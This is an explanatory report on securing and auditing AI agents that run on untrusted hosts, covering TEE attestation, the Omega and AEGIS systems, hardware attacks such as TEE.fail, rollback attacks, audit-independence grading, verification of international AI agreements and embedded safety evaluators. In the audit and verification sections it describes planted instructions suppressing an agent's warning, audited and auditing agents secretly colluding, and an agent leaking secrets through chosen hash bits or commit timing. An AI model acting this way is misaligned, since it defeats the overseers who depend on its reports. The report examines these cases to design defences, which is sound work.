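Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán worked out how an agent could travel between such devices in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (1998). Their device connects to the airline's ordinary computer and accepts only a few commands, such as loading or removing an agent. It generates its own private key, which even the airline that owns it never learns, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The fare agent would travel as follows:

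1. The traveller obtains the certificate for Airline 2's device and checks who made it and what it guarantees.
2. The traveller encrypts the whole agent with the device's public key and sends it to Airline 2.
3. Airline 2 cannot read the agent. It can only load it into the device, which decrypts the agent and runs it.
4. The agent asks for a fare and records $380.
5. The device shows the agent the certificate for Airline 3's device. If the agent agrees to go there, the device encrypts it for Airline 3 and releases it.

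Airline 2 could still keep a copy of the encrypted agent and load it again later. Wilhelm and colleagues consider an agent that carries the details of several credit cards and should reveal only one. A dishonest host could get the first card, reload the stored copy and ask for the second. The same method would reveal a secret price limit in ten runs.

The defence gives the agent a lifetime of a few days and relies on a clock and a little permanent memory in the device. When the agent starts, it checks that it has not expired and that its name is not in the memory, then writes its name there. A second copy finds the name and stops. Once the agent has expired, the device can erase the name, because any remaining copy would stop when it checked its expiry.

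### Trusting the manufacturer

With this design, the traveller has to trust the device's manufacturer instead of the airline. Wilhelm and colleagues concede that, in theory, this only replaces one required trust relationship with another, but they argue that it is still a good exchange. They expected a few hundred manufacturers and millions of hosts, so experts could inspect the manufacturers much more easily. A manufacturer also has a reputation to protect, and it gains nothing from a faulty device because it never sees the data inside. A host might bribe a manufacturer, but they leave that to the criminal law.

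They did not expect the device to be unbreakable. They proposed seals, continuous video surveillance like that at cash machines, and surprise inspections. They thought detecting tampering would be enough for most uses.

It was less clear why the airline would pay for the device, since it would have to buy it, film it and admit inspectors, while the traveller would get most of the protection. Wilhelm and colleagues answered that a company without a reputation could use the device to win customers' trust. That is a plausible reason for a new travel site, but an established airline would have had little to gain. The Sanctuary system that Hohlfeld and colleagues described in 2002 relied on other measures, including its evolving keys and certificates with security information about each server, such as audit results, so that agents could avoid untrustworthy servers.

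### How attestation works

Chipmakers have since removed much of the cost by building protection into processors that cloud companies buy anyway. This protection, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to keep the machine's owner out of a program's memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, or part of one, in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

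The traveller needs to know that the TEE is running the right harness and that nobody else is at the other end of the connection. The hardware supplies the evidence through attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. In outline:

1. The traveller builds the harness from its published source code and computes m*, a hash of the finished program. This hash is the expected measurement.
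2. The travel site loads the harness into a TEE on its own machine. The hardware hashes what it has loaded and gets m.
3. The harness creates a key pair inside the TEE. Call the public key pk.
4. The traveller sends a fresh random number n.
5. The hardware signs a report, Q = Sig(m, n, H(pk)).
6. The traveller checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate. The traveller also checks that m = m*, that n is the number just sent, and that H(pk) matches the key used on the connection.
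7. Only then does the traveller send the price limit and any passwords or keys.

If the site alters the harness, m changes. The random number stops the site from reusing last week's report. The hash of the public key stops the site from forwarding a genuine report from an honest machine while reading the traveller's messages on another.

A matching measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. The traveller, or someone the traveller trusts, has to read the source code. The build must also be reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise the traveller cannot compute m*.

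If the hardware works as intended, the harness can sign its results with a key that the travel site cannot copy. Its encrypted connection to Airline 2 also ends inside the TEE, so the site cannot change $380 to $480 before the harness records the price. On an ordinary computer, preventing that change would require Airline 2's signature.

### A protected platform for agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform that protects the harness, the model and the agent's memory in this way. The paper assumes that an attacker controls all of the cloud company's software, including the operating system, network, storage and scheduler. It excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing.

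An AMD server can run only about 500 protected virtual machines, and each took about 18 seconds to start. Omega therefore puts many agents in one virtual machine and isolates them from one another. The model runs on an Nvidia H100 processor with its own protected mode. Omega checks the H100's attestation and encrypts the data that passes between it and the AMD processor.

The traveller checks the platform once. After that, each answer comes with a short report that covers the request, the result, the agent's code and the model. Unlike a statistical audit of the provider, the report shows the traveller which model compared these five fares. Bodea and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that if a report is accepted, a genuine Omega platform produced the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation is sound.

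In tests on web tasks such as shopping, each turn with Omega took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter form of isolation. Omega was 5–20% faster than giving every agent its own protected virtual machine. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of that work. Attesting each request and its answer added about 0.2 seconds.

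These figures are provisional. The prototype lacked the hardware barriers between agents and the rest of the platform, and the researchers ran it without the start-up checks. They estimate the barriers would add at most 0.03% to the time. The comparison of turns also leaves out the time Omega needs to compute its measurements.

### A router that cannot read its traffic

Xie and colleagues protect a much smaller program. In their router, AEGIS, only a relay of 851 lines of code, running inside an enclave, handles the readable text. Billing, account selection and customer management stay on the operator's ordinary computer. The relay forwards each request and reply without changing a byte, and its measured code contains the list of model companies it may contact, so the operator cannot send a request elsewhere.

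A small program on the traveller's laptop checks the relay's attestation before it releases any text. Some earlier protected routers let customers verify the router only after it had received the request, so a failed check came too late to keep the request private.

The researchers assume that the router's operator is malicious and that the model company is honest. Like Bodea and colleagues, they exclude physical attacks and side channels. In their tests, AEGIS blocked rewritten commands, substituted software packages, password theft and attacks that waited for a trigger.

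For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay running without an enclave added 3.7, so the protection itself added about 2 milliseconds. One-megabyte requests took 52 milliseconds and four-megabyte requests took 183. The delay would therefore grow over a task if the agent sends its whole transcript at every step, though the model itself took about a second to reply even to short requests.

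The relay is short enough for a customer to check. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to review the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. A test with ten planted faults reveals little about how well the agents would find subtle ones, and the researchers present it only as evidence that such a review is feasible.

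| | Omega | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware protects | Harness, model and agent memory | A relay between the agent and the model company |
| Assumed attacker | Whoever controls the cloud company's software | The router's operator |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves |
| Main measured cost | 7% more time per turn than ordinary virtual machines | 5.7 ms per small request |

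The choice of hardware changes whom the customer has to trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Nitro does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's systems do, and that it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. AEGIS customers no longer need to trust the router's operator, but they have to trust Amazon.

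### Blocked connections and false inputs

The agent's messages still cross the host's network, and in AEGIS the host can see their size, timing and destination server. A travel site could use the same information to block only the connections to Airline 2. The protected harness would then record a timeout and sign it, and the traveller would receive a genuine report of a search that left out the cheapest fare.

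Message sizes can reveal more than the destination. Xie and colleagues cite research in which an observer reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of encrypted pieces of a streamed reply. A router's operator is especially well placed to do this, because it can send its own requests through the same accounts and learn which patterns match which text.

Like a seal, attestation cannot reveal false information that the host supplies, such as an altered price list on its disk. The host also supplies the hardware description that an operating system reads when it starts. The essay reports an attack, BadAML, in which a host used that description to run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. A measurement that covers the harness but not the hardware description would miss this attack.

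The host can stop the run, and neither system guarantees that a task will finish. AEGIS does make an interruption visible. Its relay forwards the marker that ends a reply only after the model company has sent the whole reply, so a reply that was cut off cannot be mistaken for a complete one.

### Restoring an old state

A TEE protects memory, but an agent that works for hours also has to save data on the host's disk. Suppose the harness encrypts and saves its results after each fare. After the third fare, the travel site shuts the machine down and restores the file saved after the first. The file decrypts correctly because the harness wrote it. The fares from Airlines 2 and 3 are gone, and the harness has no record of requesting them.

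This is called a rollback attack. The site could also use it for cherry-picking by restoring the agent to the moment before its decision and rerunning the model until it recommends Airline 5.

The harness can detect a rollback by numbering its saved files with a counter that only moves forward and that the host cannot reset. If the counter stands at 3 and the newest file is numbered 1, later saves are missing. Bodea and colleagues attach such a number to every entry in their agents' long-term memory. The permanent memory in Wilhelm and colleagues' device served much the same purpose by stopping a host from starting the same agent twice. AEGIS avoids the problem by saving nothing between requests, but an agent with a long task can rarely do this.

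A counter shows that the site has restored an old file, but the missing fares can be recovered only if a copy of them left the machine earlier.

### Physical attacks on commercial TEEs

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that used physical access to a server to defeat protections that cloud companies sell.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What failed |
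|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation, which the attacker could forge |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory on Intel, attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel, secrecy of keys on AMD |

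Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts. On an Intel machine with the highest trust status, they extracted the key used for its attestations and could then sign a valid report for any program, including one running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different computer.

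A travel site that did this could pass every check in step 6 while reading the agent's memory and changing the fares the agent had collected. Omega's formal proof would not apply, because it assumes that the attacker cannot forge the hardware's reports.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks such as these are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. Intel maintained the same position on scope in its own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so those processors will probably remain vulnerable as long as people use them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research.

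An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation key. Anyone who has that secret can presumably derive the key and sign false attestation reports with it.

### Who has the machine

Because of these attacks, the traveller needs to know who has physical access to the server as well as what it is running. A travel site that rents a machine from a large cloud company has little chance of attaching equipment to it, because the company guards its data centres, but a site that owns the machine can do so at any time. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also considered rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement to be plausible attackers.

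An ordinary attestation report is not enough, because it does not show where the processor is. Google publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines. According to the Ritual developer's essay, anyone can run that software on a suitable machine in a basement and get an Intel report that looks like one from Google. Microsoft and Amazon sign statements that a protected machine is in their cloud, but customers then have to rely on software they cannot fully check.

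Intel has published a standard way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools were not yet available when the developer wrote the essay. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes that organisations vouch for machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started to check locations or accept only listed processors. These measures help protect a traveller from a travel site that rents from a cloud company, but not from the cloud company itself, since it would be vouching for its own conduct.

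Such a traveller could still compare copies of the agent running at three cloud companies. According to the essay, this strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy, because all three companies would hold the price limit and any of them could leak it.

### When attestation is enough

Attestation can reasonably stand alone when four conditions hold:

- nobody with a reason to cheat can touch the machine, and someone the traveller trusts confirms where it is;
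- the information that matters arrives over encrypted connections that end inside the TEE;
- the program saves nothing between requests, or a counter protects what it saves;
- the traveller would notice a missing result and could ask again.

If the first two conditions hold but either of the others fails, commitments should be sent off the machine during the task, as in the checkpoint system of Hua and colleagues. If either of the first two fails, commitments still prevent later changes, but the traveller also needs evidence from someone other than the host.

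| Situation | Is attestation enough? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A router forwards single requests from a confirmed cloud location | Yes | Nothing |
| A travel site runs a long search on a rented cloud machine in a confirmed location | No | A commitment before each call, and a counter for saved files |
| A travel site runs the search on a machine it owns | No | Commitments, and fares signed by the airlines |
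| The agent relies on the host's own files or clock | No | A second source for the same information |

A travel site that owns the machine could forge the attestation and commit to a false record on time. The traveller would then need Airline 2's signed quote to expose the false record.

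## When the host is the party being monitored

Airline 2 had good reason to sign its $380 fare honestly, because it wanted the traveller's business. The sellers in the old model competed, so a host that falsified the results usually harmed someone who could prove it.

An originator can also send an agent to examine the host itself. For example, a regulator might want to read an AI company's safety records, or an auditor to check a manufacturer's invoices. The host may have written every record the agent reads. It benefits whenever the agent misses an incriminating record, and no rival on the agent's route has a reason to expose it.

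A host that is being monitored rarely needs to forge anything. A company that wants to conceal accidents can leave the records of them out of the folder it opens to the agent, which will then collect and seal everything there. Airline 5, by contrast, had to change or delete a fare that the agent had already collected.

### Which protections survive

| Protection | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Keys that the agent erases | Only for results sealed before the host turned dishonest |
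| Records that the host signs | Partly: the host can't later deny a record, but it can sign a false one |
| Receipts that outside services sign | Yes, for the host's dealings with outsiders who are not helping it |
| Co-signatures from neighbouring hosts | No, because one party controls every stop |
| Commitments sent off the machine | Yes against later changes, no against records the host never disclosed |
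| Encrypted functions | Partly: they can hide what the agent is looking for, but the host chooses the input |
| Rerunning or proving the computation | Yes for how the agent processed the records, no for missing records |
| Several copies and a vote | No, if every copy reads the same host's records |
| TEEs | Partly: they can protect the agent from a host that cannot tamper with the machine, but the host still supplies the files |

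Keeping the agent's question secret matters more here than it did for the traveller. If a company learns that an auditor is looking for payments to one supplier, it knows which files to remove. The auditor can get some of the same benefit without encryption by waiting until the company has handed over its records, then choosing at random what to check.

### Ten thousand records

Suppose an AI auditor has to examine 10,000 records on a company's servers, and the company has hidden 100 of them, or 1%. An independent source has a complete list. It might be a regulator that received a notice each time the company created a record. The auditor picks entries from that list at random and asks the company for each one. Every pick has a 1% chance of landing on a hidden record, so the chance of finding at least one gap in 300 picks is

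1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the auditor has only the company's own list, the company can remove the same 100 entries, leaving 9,900. The auditor will get the record for every remaining entry it requests. Even if the auditor reads all 9,900, seals each result and sends every commitment on time, it will find nothing wrong.

| Records hidden | Chance of a gap in 300 checks, independent list | Chance of a gap in 300 checks, company's list |
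|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0 |

A random sample of 300 would probably miss a single hidden accident report. When both lists are on a computer, the auditor should compare every entry instead of sampling, because a program can check 10,000 entries almost instantly. Sampling makes sense when each check takes effort, such as telephoning a supplier to ask whether it sent a particular invoice.

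An incomplete list can still be useful if the company does not know what is on it. Suppose the regulator's list covers only half of the records. If the company hides records without knowing which ones are listed, about 1% of the listed records will be missing, and 300 checks will still find a missing record about 95% of the time. If the company knows what is listed, it can hide 100 unlisted records and pass every check. The regulator should therefore keep its list secret until the company has handed over its records.

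A gap does not prove that the company hid anything, since it may have lost the record or the regulator may have made a mistake. The company could also fill the gap with an invented record. The auditor can catch that only if the source kept the contents of each record, or at least a hash of them.

### Grading an audit's independence

The 10,000 records show why an auditor can be honest and competent and still depend on the company for its evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way to report that dependence. Their protocol gives an audit three grades from 0 to 3:

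| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor shares with the audited AI system | E: who could still falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, host or provider |
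| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before committing to them |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data | Someone who breaks the hardware's attestation |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a dishonest company needs only one weakness to exploit. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the company's own model and relies on the AI system's account of itself, the grades are (3, 0, 0) and the audit scores 0. If a company will not reveal which components it uses, S cannot exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, must issue the final opinion.

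The S grade reflects the chance that two AI systems will make the same mistake. Let p be the chance that each one misses a fault, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each system misses 10% of faults (p = 10%) and their misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both. If their misses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), 10% escape both, so the second system adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, at which 4.9% of faults would escape both systems. The judges in that study scored text, so the figure may not hold for audits.

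Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the protocol to an AI agent that matches a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts. They compare three configurations:

- A: the agent reports on itself.
- B: the company's internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs.
- C: an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a fixed set of matching rules, and the records come from attested hardware with a log that outsiders witness.

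The table gives the calculated chance that each audit finds and reports a fault that the original agent missed.

| Fault | A (0, 0, 0) | B (1, 0, 1) | C (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: hidden instructions in a supplier's note stop the agent raising a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| F2: a duplicate invoice names a different payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| F3: an operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
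| F4: the audited and auditing agents secretly cooperate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they are not measurements of real audits. For instance, the 5.9% figure assumes that the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed and that internal auditors report 60% of what they find. Other plausible values give results between 2.0% and 15.7%.

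The zeros for B in the last two rows are more informative, because they follow from the assumption that nobody can detect those faults in logs that the operator can rewrite. In the same model, even an auditor who is appointed by a regulator and uses a different AI system catches no F3 or F4 faults if it has only the provider's logs, though it catches 85.9% of F1 faults and all F2 faults.

The four faults leave out the most worrying cases for a monitored host. None of them involves a company that invents records from the beginning. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add this as a fifth fault, no audit with an E grade below 3 has any chance of catching it. In the earlier example, even an audit with the top grade for evidence could miss the 100 hidden records, because attested hardware would prove only that the agent had correctly read the other 9,900.

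Ghanem and Al-Bander recognise this limit and deal with it separately from the grades. Each important record must come with a statement of its scope, covering whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They cite a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, reading stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of a cut-off page is valid, but it covers only the part before the cut.

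The AI auditor would have to admit in its statement that it chose its 300 records from the company's own list. This admission would stop the auditor from claiming that the company had disclosed everything, but it would not uncover the hidden records.

### Evidence from outside the host's control

The auditor needed a list that the company had not written, and such evidence is harder to find when the monitored host is a country or a large AI company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

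They divide the verifier's task into checking that the uses of AI chips a state declares are accurate and permitted, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses, which correspond to the 100 hidden records, could take place in a known data centre or a secret one.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
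|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what the chips ran | The verifier may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | The analysis has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate trusted computers |
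| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from people, computers and communications | Other countries cannot easily check it |

A full version of each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

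### Hashing the traffic between chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips in a cluster constantly exchange data while training or running it. A network tap is a device that intercepts this traffic. Baker and colleagues describe taps that both sides have vetted and that look for differences between the traffic and the host's declaration. One way to do this without copying the host's secrets is to use hashes:

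1. Both sides inspect the taps and install them on the cables between the chips.
2. The taps hash the traffic in each short period and keep only the hashes.
3. The host declares which programs and data it used, and keeps what is needed to repeat the work.
4. The verifier picks some of the periods at random.
5. A small cluster that both sides trust repeats the declared work for those periods and hashes the traffic it produces.
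6. If the hashes differ, the host has to explain why.

The taps serve the same purpose as the regulator's list, because the host cannot remove a period from them. If the host did undeclared work in 1% of the periods, checking 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing that work.

Comparing hashes works only if the repeated run matches the original exactly, because a single rounding difference changes the whole hash. The host would therefore have to run its software deterministically. Otherwise the taps would have to store the traffic rather than its hash, so that the verifier could allow for small differences, but the traffic may reveal the model's weights.

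The taps would also miss work that stays inside one chip or server, because it never crosses a monitored cable. This is less of a problem for training a very large model than for running a small one. More generally, Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

### Measuring power

Power use is harder to hide than data, since a busy chip uses electricity whatever it is computing. The verifier compares the energy the data centre used with the energy the declared work should have needed.

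For illustration, take a data centre with 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt. If all of them run for 30 days, they use

10,000 × 1 kW × 720 h = 7.2 million kWh

The verifier repeats parts of the declared work on trusted computers and estimates that all of it should have used 6.5 million kWh. The remaining 0.7 million kWh could run about 970 chips for the month. But if the estimate could be 10% too low, the declared work might have used 7.15 million kWh, which explains almost the entire difference. The accuracy of the estimate therefore determines how large a secret project the host can run undetected.

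A host could also make room for secret work by pretending that its software is inefficient. Suppose it declares that a training run achieves 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, but its real software reaches 40%. The run then needs only three quarters of the declared time. The host can use the chips for something else during the remaining quarter, and the power readings will look normal.

To catch this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency, and the corresponding power use, among the unsolved problems. Another is detecting programs and data designed to deceive a verifier who reruns only part of the work. The sensors also need protection, because a host could bypass a meter with a second cable.

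Even an accurate meter shows only how much work the chips did. It cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one of the same size, or detect an undeclared second data centre. Finding such a site would depend more on intelligence agencies, staff and additional evidence such as satellite images.

Staff can reveal hidden work without seeing any of the measurements. If 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A host can reduce this chance by telling fewer people and choosing loyal ones, but it then has to run the project with a smaller team.

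### An AI agent as the verifier's representative

Someone has to examine the traffic, programs and records, and the host may consider all of them secret. An AI agent could examine them on the verifier's behalf and report only whether the host had followed the rules. The two sides could then erase the agent along with everything it had read, whereas they cannot erase what a human inspector remembers.

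The agent would need a computer that neither side controls alone. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and the agent could run on one of those. On the host's ordinary servers, it would be as exposed as the fare agent was on the travel site's servers.

The two sides would also have to agree on the model. A model from the host might share the blind spots of the systems it was examining, or the host might have trained it to overlook violations. A model from the verifier might be searching for the host's secrets to pass to the verifier. Either model could also follow instructions that the host had planted in its records, as in fault F1, which is a particular danger with a monitored host because it can write as many of those records as it likes.

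The host's fear of leaks is reasonable. Baker and colleagues warn that poorly designed verification could compromise sensitive information, and they treat the theft of models, data and code as a central risk. The simplest safeguard is to limit what the agent can send out. If its report must be one of 1,024 fixed answers, the report can reveal at most ten bits, which is enough to give a verdict but far too little to leak a model's weights.

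Commitments need more care because a hash looks random. An agent that wanted to leak a secret could add a random number to its record and keep changing it until the first 20 bits of the hash matched part of the secret. This would take about a million attempts, which a computer can make very quickly. The host can block this by adding its own random number:

1. The agent computes c = H(record ‖ r), where r is its own random number, and gives c to the host.
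2. The host chooses a random number s, gives it to the agent and publishes H(c ‖ s).

The agent can't control the published bits because it doesn't know s when it chooses r. The host can't later substitute a different record without changing the hash. The agent could still send a signal by varying when it commits, so the two sides should fix the schedule in advance.

A host that reviews the agent's report for secrets could use the same power to suppress bad news. Both sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how to interpret a missing report. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could presume that a party that won't cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation.

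### Who may redact the findings

AI companies have begun to face the same conflict with human evaluators, who need to see a company's secrets to judge its safety and then want to publish their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, with roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models.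 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can ask them to delay publication and redact confidential information, though the details differ between evaluators.

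Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

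Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can appeal to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI.

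| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the company redact? | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, on request | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| What can it keep out entirely? | Nothing, beyond those redactions | Employees' statements that it won't confirm and Apollo can't establish | Results about internal-only models |
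| Can the evaluator tell readers about the limits? | Yes, and say whether a redaction was justified | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's terms formally give it less control over publication, but it can still redact most of the useful evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that report. The October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

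Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument, although METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This makes a redaction less harmful than a hidden record, because readers can see that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. The AI auditor that had only the company's list did not know the 100 records existed.

Evaluators' ability to find such records depends more on access than on publication rights. An employee can mention a test or an incident that appears in none of the documents, so staff can serve as the independent list. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety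 research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If the company chooses which employees evaluators can talk to, the evaluators still partly rely on the company's own list.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same point in September and added that there is no settled system for funding it.

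The scope of the work is also in dispute. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

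None of these arrangements would reach Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade for control of the auditor, because the companies choose the evaluators and no third party can enforce the evaluators' access. Evidence that consists of ordinary company logs would probably receive a grade of 1. A regulator could improve the grade for control by appointing the evaluators. To improve the grade for evidence, the companies would have to give an outsider a commitment to their logs before they knew what the evaluators would ask for.

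Evaluators can protect their own findings more easily. An evaluator such as METR, Apollo or Transluce could add a long random number to its complete report and publish a hash of the result before sending a draft to the company. If a court or regulator later obtained the unredacted report and the random number, it could check that nobody had changed the findings during the company's review.
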